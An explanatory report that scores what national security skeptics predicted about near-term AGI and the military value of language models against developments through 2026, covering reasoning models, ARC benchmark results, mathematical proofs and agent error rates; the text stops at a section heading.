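# What national security skeptics of near-term AGI predicted, and what happened from 2023 to 2026

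## Who the skeptics were and how their claims can be scored

Between 2023 and 2025, some officials, analysts and scholars in American national security argued that artificial general intelligence was not close, that the language models behind products like ChatGPT had little to offer armed forces yet, or both. AI companies released stronger models every few months during that period, so many of these claims can now be compared with what happened. Judging them requires knowing what the terms meant and what each person claimed.

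### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognition across most or all tasks. There is no agreed test for it. In 2025 RAND, a nonprofit research organization, and Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers on the AGI race and let each contributor define the term. Most of the definitions in the resulting volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), include performance at or above human level on tasks that matter, a general rather than narrow scope, and some autonomy.

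The skeptics' definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defines AGI as technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at least as well as people do. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, requires a system at least as capable as the human mind and able to learn new things. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) defines it as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every area. A machine that could do the desk work of an engineer or a lawyer, but could not learn a new trade on the job or exercise command in a war, might meet Kannegieter's definition but would not meet Lindsay's. Some analysts would drop the term altogether. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security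 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls it arbitrary.

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question piece by piece, adding a likely continuation each time. Because likely text is not always true, a model will sometimes present made-up information as fact. Engineers call this hallucination, and defense officials raised it more often than any other complaint in 2023.

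A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Kannegieter wrote in August 2024 with GPT-4 in view, while Horowitz and Kahn were responding to GPT-5 a year later, so their claims about "current models" refer to different systems. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a command line. A reader may catch a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may base its next ten steps on a mistake.

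### Why AGI became a defense question

AGI entered defense debates through the argument that the first country to build AI capable of AI research might extend its lead until no rival could catch up, because each system could help build a better one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this argument in June 2024 in a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. He wrote, in words that Kannegieter quotes, that reaching superintelligence first would give the United States or China "a decisive economic and military advantage." In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that destabilizing AI developments "could rupture the balance of power" and make war between great powers more likely. Politicians also took up the theme. Horowitz and Kahn recount that a bipartisan congressional commission on China called in 2024 for an effort on the scale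 of the Manhattan Project, and that in July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill requiring the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee.

Companies with products to sell helped promote the idea. Just after President Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Several skeptics treated this kind of commercial interest as a reason for suspicion. It is a fair reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

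The case for a race to AGI rests on two separate claims, that AGI is near and that whoever builds it first wins. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND and Perry World House volume, disputes only the second. He argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable or provide a perfect defense against its missiles, so even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade such a rival. Nobody can test his argument until AGI exists. Claims about timing are easier to check, as are more modest claims about whether armed forces found language models useful.

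### Webster's three camps, and a wider definition

Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, made the best-known attempt to sort the people in this debate. His *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, published on August 1, 2025, divides those who work on AI and national security into three camps.

Sprinters think AGI is coming soon and that the first country to get it will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, lead. Webster places Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk in this group, along with part of the security community, including Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Their strategy is to spend everything on the race, which Webster says could mean cutting back or scrapping a next-generation fighter or attack submarine.

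Marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector, with large but incremental gains. They care more about using existing models than about training the best one. Webster considers them the dominant camp among experts in both the United States and China, and names Elsa Kania and Jordan Schneider as members. Skeptics, in Webster's sense, believe that AGI is decades away if it comes at all, and they compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble. They would put scarce money into ships and long-range weapons and treat AI as "guilty until proven useful." His examples are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Webster recommended the marathoners' strategy for the time being, largely because a government can scale it up or down as events require.

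These labels separate people who would adopt AI quickly from people who would hold back, which makes sense for discussing what Washington should do but works less well for checking forecasts. Webster's marathoners expect AI to reshape industries "without triggering artificial general intelligence by 2030, or possibly ever," so they, like the skeptics, deny that AGI is near. If somebody built AGI in 2028, both groups would be wrong.

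So "skeptic" here has a wider meaning than Webster's. It means an official, analyst or scholar who addressed a defense or foreign policy audience and doubted near-term AGI, the military value of language models, or both. This definition includes Horowitz and Kahn, although they urge Washington to treat competition with China as "a marathon, not a sprint" and would belong to Webster's middle camp. It also includes Pentagon officials who in 2023 discussed ChatGPT but not AGI.

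### The main authors

The earliest of the main figures held office, and the sources for their views are press reports of spoken remarks. Frank Kendall gave his opinion of ChatGPT in an online interview on June 22, 2023, which DefenseScoop's *Kendall* (2023) and Breaking Defense's *Kendall* (2023) covered. Maynard Holliday spoke at a technology conference the same month, and Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Ambitious AI Plans Look Less and Less Like ChatGPT* (2023) reported his remarks. Craig Martell spoke at the DEF CON hacker convention that summer, and The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* summarized his talk.

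From 2024, skeptics published their doubts in essays and reports. Kannegieter wrote a point-by-point reply to Aschenbrenner. RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* questions whether ever larger language models will lead to AGI, according to a summary from the American Enterprise Institute. Plummer (2025) argued in *The Case for Caution* that the armed forces should not yet reorganize around AI.

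| Date | Name | Post at the time | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Frank Kendall | Secretary of the Air Force | Military value of language models |
| June 2023 | Maynard Holliday | Deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies, Department of Defense | Pentagon policy on commercial chatbots |
| August 2023 | Craig Martell | Chief digital and AI officer, Department of Defense | Reliability of language models |
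| August 2024 | Trent Kannegieter | Chief of staff of a division at Blue River Technology | Timing of AGI; technical obstacles |
| 2025 | RAND team, *Charting Multiple Courses* | Researchers at RAND | Technical route to AGI |
| September 2025 | Michael Horowitz | Director of Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania | Timing of AGI; advice on adoption |
| September 2025 | Lauren Kahn | Senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Timing of AGI; advice on adoption |
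| November 2025 | Jon Lindsay | Associate professor at Georgia Tech | Whether AGI is possible at all; human judgment in war |
| December 2025 | Morgan Plummer | Vice president at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group | Reliability in combat; advice on force design |

The skeptics disagreed about why AGI was not near, which affects how their claims should be scored. Kannegieter thought that none of the obstacles he listed was inherently unsolvable, but that they would take new tools and more time. According to AEI, the RAND team doubted one route to AGI, making language models larger, which leaves other routes open. Lindsay thought the idea of AGI rested on a misunderstanding of human intelligence. A breakthrough in a new kind of AI would therefore count heavily against Lindsay's view but hardly at all against RAND's.

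They also disagreed about how fast to adopt the AI that already existed, and some wanted to move quickly. Horowitz had run the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy in 2023. He and Kahn later argued for "rapid adoption" across government, which they expected to require billions of dollars in procurement. Kendall had asked his scientific advisers for a standing group to help bring in AI technologies "as quickly as possible." Martell's job was to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, and he named coding as one good use for language models. Plummer wanted the Pentagon to use AI "aggressively wherever it is ready for adoption," but objected to redesigning the forces around it. Even Lindsay, the most scathing of the group about AGI, wrote that AI systems have an important role in national security organizations.

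A writer's employer also doesn't reveal which camp the writer belongs to. RAND published the doubts about scaling, but it also employed Mitre and Predd, whose *On the Geopolitics of AGI* takes seriously the prospect that AI could soon match people in nearly every economically and militarily significant domain. Horowitz helped edit the volume on the AGI race in the same month that he called AGI a delusion in print. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes those debates as polarized, which is a fair description of their tone, but the positions were too varied to fit into two camps.

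### How to score a claim

Scoring starts from the speaker's own words, including the hedges. Two 2023 headlines left the hedges out, and scoring those headlines would attribute failed predictions to Martell and Holliday that they didn't make. In The Decoder's headline, Martell warned against generative AI in the military, but according to the article, he warned against using it without effective ways to validate the output. Defense One's headline suggested that the Pentagon was moving away from ChatGPT's kind of technology. In the article, Holliday said, "We are not going to use ChatGPT in its present instantiation," and immediately added that large language models "have a lot of utility."

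The next step is to decide whether a claim is a description, a prediction, or advice. Kendall's remark in June 2023 that he found "limited utility in that type of AI for the military, so far" described the present, so it should be tested against the software available then, not the models of 2026. He came closer to a prediction when he added that there was a way to go before the military could rely on such tools for operational orders, but he did not say how long that would take. Plummer's call to slow any reorganization of the services around AI is policy advice, which can be wise or foolish but can't be scored as a forecast. Many essays mix all three in a single paragraph, and the advice often rests on an unstated forecast.

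Scoring also depends on each claim's dates and conditions. Kannegieter, answering a claim about 2027, wrote that scale alone "will not catapult progress to AGI in three years without additional innovation." If AGI arrived by 2027 through some new method, he could fairly say that his prediction did not cover it. Lindsay's claims are easier to score because he names particular years. Each claim should be judged by its author's own definition of AGI.

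After that, a claim receives one of five verdicts:

- Failed: something the author ruled out has happened, or something the author predicted did not happen in time.
- Held: the date has passed or the condition has applied, and events fit the author's words. A description of the present holds if it was accurate when the author made it.
- Held in part: the claim bundled several assertions and only some proved right, or it had the direction right and the size or speed wrong.
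- Not yet due: the date lies beyond December 2026. The evidence may already lean one way, but a lean is not a verdict.
- Too vague to score: two fair-minded readers could look at the same events and disagree about whether the claim came true.

The reasons behind a forecast should be scored separately from its date. Kannegieter doubted AGI by 2027 because, among other things, he thought that language models could not reason, that good training data might run short and that nobody knew how to stop hallucinations. If 2027 passed without AGI but one of those obstacles had been overcome, he would have been right about the date and wrong about part of his reasoning. The accuracy of the reasons is probably more useful than the accuracy of the date for deciding whose judgment to trust next time.

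Webster's essay contains a prediction that is hard to score. After describing the three camps, he writes that AGI acquisition "appears unlikely in the near-term," and he concludes that the sprinters' strategy therefore loses some of its appeal, which is policy advice rather than a prediction. The prediction has no date. "Near-term" might mean a year, which would have ended in August 2026, or it might mean before 2030, the horizon he mentions when he discusses the other camps. The prediction also has no measurable threshold, because he defines AGI only as "human-level intelligence" and does not say which tasks a system would have to perform, or how well. And because "unlikely" allows some chance that AGI would be acquired in that period, its acquisition would count against his prediction without proving it wrong.

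Webster's verdict is too vague to score, though it looks stronger if read as a one-year claim with a strict definition than as a five-year claim with a loose one. A scorable version would have been something like "no single system will do the full work of a senior intelligence analyst, unaided, before the end of 2027," with a probability attached. The omission is understandable in a strategy essay and typical of the genre.

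### Two biases to watch for

Skeptics' wrong predictions are easier to find than their correct ones. When an official dismisses a technology and the same department buys it two years later, journalists and rivals repeat the quotation for years. But if an analyst correctly predicts that some dramatic change will not happen this year, there is no event to report, and nobody goes back to check. A collection of well-known skeptical statements will therefore overrepresent failures. Scoring all the checkable claims in a given text, including the dull ones, corrects some of this bias. The people in the table are still not a random sample, so a count of their hits and misses would not give an error rate for skeptics in general.

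The other bias is to treat a failed forecast as proof of a bad policy. Holliday paired his refusal to use ChatGPT as it then stood with a plan to train models on the department's own data and run them, with encryption, on computing power it controlled. Keeping military data off an outside company's servers is sensible whether or not the models improve. Plummer wanted an independent team to try to break every AI system before it entered a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. That advice would still be sound if AI progressed much faster than he expected. A correct forecast doesn't prove a policy good, either. A government could be right that AGI was decades away, neglect ordinary AI for that reason, and fall behind a rival that had put the existing tools to work.

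## The claim that language models could not reason and would stop improving

Several skeptics believed that language models imitate their training text and cannot reason about anything new. They cited test scores as evidence, which makes this claim easier to check than most of what they wrote. Few of them said outright that the models would stop improving, and Horowitz and Kahn granted in September 2025 that AI systems "continue to improve." More often, skeptics claimed that companies would not reach AGI just by building larger models and training them on more text.

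### Kannegieter's argument

Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027 by extending a trend. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. He expected a similar increase in computing power to produce a model roughly as capable as a top graduate student, and then something more capable. Kannegieter objected that this put two different kinds of ability on one scale. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can do, but language models also invented court cases for legal briefs and suggested thickening pizza sauce with glue.

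His main objection concerned reasoning, by which he meant handling situations that the training data does not contain. People do this by learning a rule in one setting and applying it in another. Kannegieter thought that language models learn only which pieces of text tend to go together, so they perform well close to their training data and badly away from it. He offered four findings as evidence:

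- Models that had learned a sentence of the form "A is B" could not complete "B is" with A any more often than with a random name.
- GPT-4 could do arithmetic with one- and two-digit numbers but never got above 10 percent accuracy once the numbers reached five digits.
- The best model scored 43 percent on ARC in July 2024, while people averaged 84 percent. ARC is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.
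- Models could write snippets of code but failed at simple adjustments that depended on the same programming language's principles.

He also rejected some evidence that models build an internal picture of the world. In 2023 researchers had plotted cities on a map from a language model's data, and most landed on or near the right continent. Kannegieter answered that people write about Dallas and Houston together far more often than about Dallas and Hamburg, so a system that tracked only word associations would also put neighboring cities close together. He added that a real model of geography would not place cities hundreds of miles out to sea.

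The next argument concerned the limits of training data. Analysts' median estimate was that high-quality public text would run out in 2028. Copyright lawsuits might cut off some of it sooner, and AI-generated text might pollute the rest. Much expertise had never been written down, and some, like a master chef's, perhaps could not be. Aschenbrenner had suggested that computers could generate new training data, but Kannegieter asked how anyone would know that such data matched the real world.

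Aschenbrenner had also argued that better ways of using models would bring out abilities they already had. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Kannegieter replied that this works only if the model picks the right subquestions and answers each one correctly, which itself requires the reasoning ability in dispute, and he concluded that "scale alone is not a solution."

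Kannegieter's argument is well built, but almost all of it depends on the claim that language models cannot reason. He dismissed tools, prompting and computer-generated data largely because a model that cannot reason would misuse them. If engineers found a way to train models to reason, most of the other obstacles he described would also become much smaller.

### The same doubts in 2025 and 2026

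By the end of 2024, some people in the industry were voicing similar doubts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" (Fortune, 2025). Scaling laws are observed patterns linking a model's performance to its size and training data. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the debate about them and said they are "not physical laws" (Fortune, 2025).

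According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* gave several reasons why "hyperscaling," the continual enlargement of language models, might not lead to AGI. Models sounded confident when they were wrong, recited memorized material, and stumbled when someone rephrased a simple problem. Good training text was finite, and energy costs were becoming prohibitive. The paper therefore recommended that the United States support a range of methods to supplement language models, including neural networks with physical laws built in and computing modeled on the brain.

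Many specialists agreed with the national security skeptics. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* covered a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, found a "chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who considered it unwise to rely on large models alone. The skeptics were therefore repeating a common expert view, and the field shared most of their errors on this subject.

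In September 2025 Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still had the same weaknesses as those of 2022: shallow reasoning, brittle generalization, hallucinations, no long-term memory, and no genuine metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) or continual learning. They thought GPT-5, released the month before, looked like a normal advance.

William Marcellino, a linguist who oversees RAND's development of AI tools, made an unusually blunt version of this claim as late as February 2026. In the RAND interview *What to Expect from AI in 2026*, he said that language models only find patterns. He said they have no memory, cannot handle symbolic thought, can't "do" math, and are "always going to fail as complexity rises." He also predicted big productivity gains and said that he loved working with the technology.

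### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, six weeks after Kannegieter's article appeared. It is a language model, but OpenAI added a stage of training that changed what the model learns from.

In the added stage, engineers give the model problems to solve rather than more text to predict. They choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, with many intermediate steps, and the program marks each attempt right or wrong. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, or learning from reward.

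In one common version, the reward for an attempt is its mark minus the average mark of its batch. If the model gets four of sixteen attempts right, the average is 4/16, or 0.25, so each right attempt earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one earns 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If fifteen of the sixteen were right, each right attempt would earn only about 0.06, because the model has little left to learn from that problem. If all sixteen were wrong, every attempt would earn zero and the model would learn nothing. Engineers therefore need a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

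Over many problems, the model learns whatever habits lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, and nobody has to write out solutions for it to copy.

A reasoning model can also use more computation on a harder question by writing more steps before it answers. For *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, tried one OpenAI model on a set of puzzle games at several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model scored 17.5 percent at low effort, 38.6 percent at medium, 54.8 percent at high and 62.7 percent at the maximum. The run at maximum effort also cost less than the one at low effort, about $26,000 against $38,000. Scores didn't rise with every increase in effort, since the model scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning effort, twice its score at low effort.

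This kind of training addresses Kannegieter's objection to chain-of-thought prompting. He was right that step-by-step work depends on choosing good subquestions and answering them correctly. Prompting a model to work in steps may produce only text that looks like careful work. Reinforcement learning rewards steps that lead to a right answer, so it trains the skill he said was missing. His judgment of prompting was reasonable for the models of mid-2024, but the claim that chain of thought would not get models past the reasoning problem was wrong.

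The method also eases the data shortage, because the model generates its own attempts and the checking program serves as the outside reference that Kannegieter asked for. Near the end of his article, he noted that most language models could not be trained like AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because most tasks lack a clear win or loss. Mathematics and much of programming do have an equivalent, which engineers used to train models. His point still has force for tasks without one, such as judging whether an intelligence assessment is sound.

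### ARC, from 43 percent to 100 percent

Kannegieter chose ARC because its puzzles are new to the solver and need no language, so it is a fair test of his claim. ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 still uses grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing.

Current scores for all three come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Earlier scores on the second version come from the trackers AI Stats and There's An AI For That, and those on the third come from Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The November score for the standard setup is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

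| Test | Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2024 | Best model | 43% | Kannegieter |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 and several others | 98.5% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% | AI Stats |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | There's An AI For That |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | There's An AI For That |
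| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | Particle.news |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% when it kept its earlier reasoning | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% when it kept its earlier reasoning | Faisal |

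Models scored poorly at first on each new version of ARC-AGI, which seemed to prove the skeptics right. When Horowitz and Kahn wrote of "brittle generalization," the newest OpenAI model was solving about a tenth of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared the following March, the leading models all scored below 1 percent on games that people solved reliably. In both cases, models closed most of the gap within about eight months. Kannegieter's 43 percent figure therefore fairly described 2024, but his inference from it, that models would not learn underlying rules, proved wrong.

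How GPT-6 Astra played the games also counts against the idea that it matches memorized patterns. As it explored a game, the model wrote notes in its own shorthand on where each object was, which control moved it and what to do next. ARC Prize described these notes as a compact symbolic model of the game. Seven months earlier, Marcellino had said that language models can't handle symbolic thought. Kannegieter's explanation of the city map doesn't work here either, because the games came without instructions and the model had no collection of sentences in which their rules appeared together.

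The foundation compared the model with about 500 members of the public. At maximum effort, and with its earlier reasoning available, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. This surprised ARC Prize as well as the skeptics, because it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. People still cost far less, since the model's best run cost nearly $19,000, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

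A serious objection to relying on ARC scores is that companies can prepare for a famous test, so a high score may reflect practice with that kind of puzzle. Faisal reports that in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, a model with only 76 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after its makers trained it from scratch. Nobody would call such a model generally intelligent, yet GPT-5 had scored only 9.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 the year before. ARC Prize says that a perfect score on its third test would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

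### Mathematics as a test of reasoning

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid that objection, since there is no known answer to train a model on. FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult original problems, partly avoids it. Its creators know the answers but keep most of the problems unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen them. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most forecasters, predicted that models would reach 32 percent on the benchmark by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he reported that they had reached 94 percent by September.

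Then models began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture states that if removing any single line from a connected network of points and lines would not split it in two, then one can choose a set of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice.

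In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). OpenAI also produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force. Faisal notes that the ARC Prize team cited both proofs as products of the same abilities that its games test.

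Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, though by his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." Because of his guidance, the proof is stronger evidence that a model can reason correctly about something new than that it can choose a research direction alone. Kannegieter had denied that language models could reason, and his definition of reasoning involved going beyond the training data. By that definition his claim has failed, and so has Marcellino's statement that language models can't do math.

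The five-digit arithmetic score is harder to follow up. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 single-digit products, which then have to be added. GPT-4 usually tried to give the answer without writing out these steps. A reasoning model can write them out, and an agent can pass the whole problem to a calculator. The best models may still make mistakes when they answer long multiplications without showing their work, as most mathematicians would. Kannegieter's figure was accurate for GPT-4, but he took it as a sign that models had not learned the rules of multiplication and could only imitate examples. That conclusion looks wrong for systems that can write long proofs that pass an automatic checker.

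His evidence about code has aged similarly. When ARC Prize's researchers let Astra run its own programs during the games, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added code for combat and the movements of patrolling guards, and checked its predictions against what it saw. That goes well beyond a simple adjustment to a snippet. But puzzles and proofs don't test the finding about "A is B", which concerns how training stores facts inside a model. That finding accurately described the models of its time.

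### Data, scale and "additional innovation"

The estimate that good public text will run out around 2028 cannot be tested yet and may well prove accurate. It mattered to Kannegieter's argument because he expected a shortage to slow the models down, but so far new training methods have kept them improving. ARC Prize lists more than three dozen model releases and updates from June to November 2026, and the top scores were still rising at the end of that period. RAND's warning that energy costs were becoming prohibitive has not come true either, at least in the short term.

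Kannegieter's remark about unrecorded expertise has held up better than his worry about the supply of text. Reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check whether an answer is right. It helps much less with what an experienced negotiator knows but has never written down. The resulting abilities can be uneven. Marcellino's example was a model that can win gold in a mathematics competition but will also generate the claim that joining a video call lets a person exist in two places at once.

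Kannegieter's three-year claim about scale runs until August 2027, but it can no longer be proven wrong, because he made an exception for "additional innovation," which has since arrived. He was right about what progress would require. Much of the improvement after 2024 came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when models are used, not only from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to determine exactly how much each contributed.

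Aschenbrenner deserves some of that credit too. He had named chain of thought and an "internal monologue" among the improvements he expected, though he offered little proof that they would work, and Kannegieter criticized him for writing about them in the conditional. Kannegieter was right that an innovation was necessary, but it came from an approach he had considered and dismissed.

He also misjudged how long the new tools would take, and discussed a ten-year delay as a realistic possibility. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the assumption that AGI must be far away if it needs a new discovery. It lists the main discoveries that led to current models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design that language models use) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought with extra computation in 2024.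 The recent ones arrived only a few years apart, so needing another of that size doesn't imply a long wait, although the next one may not come as quickly.

RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses* was wrong that models only recite memorized material, but partly right to doubt hyperscaling. Developers did need more than size, though they found it in a new way of training language models. None of the gains described here came from brain-inspired computing or physics-based networks. The recommendation to fund a portfolio is advice rather than a prediction, so it can't be scored, but it may yet look wise. RAND's *Research and Commentary* page still features work on how well American innovation would cope if future breakthroughs depend on something other than ever-larger language models.

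### Memory and continual learning

Horowitz and Kahn's list described the models of September 2025, so most of it should be judged against those models. "Brittle generalization" was accurate then, as the ARC-AGI-2 score of 9.9 percent suggests, but it became much less accurate over the next year. "Shallow reasoning" was only partly accurate even in September 2025, because reasoning models were already doing well in mathematics competitions. The essay names no test for metacognition, so that item is too vague to score. Memory and continual learning are the strongest items on the list, and work from 2026 tends to support Horowitz and Kahn on both.

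A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training. The model can use the text of the current conversation, up to a length limit, but it keeps nothing when the conversation ends. Any longer memory requires separate software that saves information and supplies it again later.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much depends on that software. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored low on the test. Its engineers changed two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other compressed long histories so that they still fit in its context window. The model's scores tripled, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup.

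ARC Prize later adopted a similar arrangement as a second official setup, alongside the standard one in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Scores differ widely between the two setups. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with its maker's memory features and 49.8 percent without them, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, 81.2 percent. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for research papers in the foundation's 2026 contest for work in which they gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

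Horowitz and Kahn's point about memory therefore held in 2025 and still holds in part. The models still do not remember by themselves, but engineers have built substitutes that work well over the length of a task. A defense user who buys a complete system may not care whether the model or the software around it provides the memory, but the difference matters when comparing scores, because the same model can get a mediocre or nearly perfect score depending on that software.

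The claim about continual learning has held up best. Continual learning means learning from experience and keeping the result, the way an analyst improves by following one country's air force for a year. GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game within a single session faster than most people, but its weights don't change, so without saved notes it would have to learn the game again the next day. Saved notes help with facts and procedures, but whether they can replace the skill people build through practice is an open question.

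Some researchers doubt that they can. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes efforts to build systems that learn how the world works from images and other observations, predict the results of their actions, and improve by trial and error. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

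## The claim that errors would keep AI from doing long technical work

Kannegieter also objected that models hallucinate, which would be a problem even for a model that reasons well. Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on AI systems taking over AI research, which means working for days on one problem while each result rests on earlier ones. Kannegieter thought a research bot that made things up "even a small share of the time," and then built on what it had made up, would soon be "hallucination-filled and useless."

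He added that being mostly reliable wasn't enough, since nobody would get into a self-driving car that was only 90 percent accurate. Companies that used AI for important decisions still needed people to check it. Even Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called hallucinations "an inherent feature" of language models.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Kannegieter gave no numbers, but his argument can be put mathematically. If a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, then the chance of finishing correctly is pⁿ, assuming mistakes are independent. A model that is 99 percent reliable at each step would finish a 100-step task correctly about 37 percent of the time.

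| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that does very well in a short conversation could therefore fail at nearly every long project. But the same formula implies that small gains in reliability let a model complete much longer tasks, because halving the error rate doubles the number of steps at which it has an even chance of success. That number is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, or 69 steps at a 1 percent error rate and 693 at 0.1 percent.

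Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, which the formula leaves out. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again. Suppose it fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes before moving on. The rate of uncorrected mistakes then falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent, though the checking takes some extra time and computing power. Lean proofs are an extreme case, because the software rejects any step that doesn't follow.

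Kannegieter had expected models to misuse such tools, but he underestimated how far tests can replace a model's own judgment in programming. A crash reveals an error even if the model can't tell good code from bad. His point is stronger where no test exists. An agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction or invents a plausible source may get no error message, and later steps then build on the mistake.

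The assumption that mistakes are independent also looks wrong. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, runs each agent several times on the same task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from random mistakes accumulating over many steps, most tasks would have mixed results. If each of six attempts had an even chance of success, only about 3 percent of tasks would end in all successes or all failures. GPT-5 seems to have failed mainly because it couldn't do certain tasks, and fewer random slips would not have fixed that.

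### Mitre's million programmers

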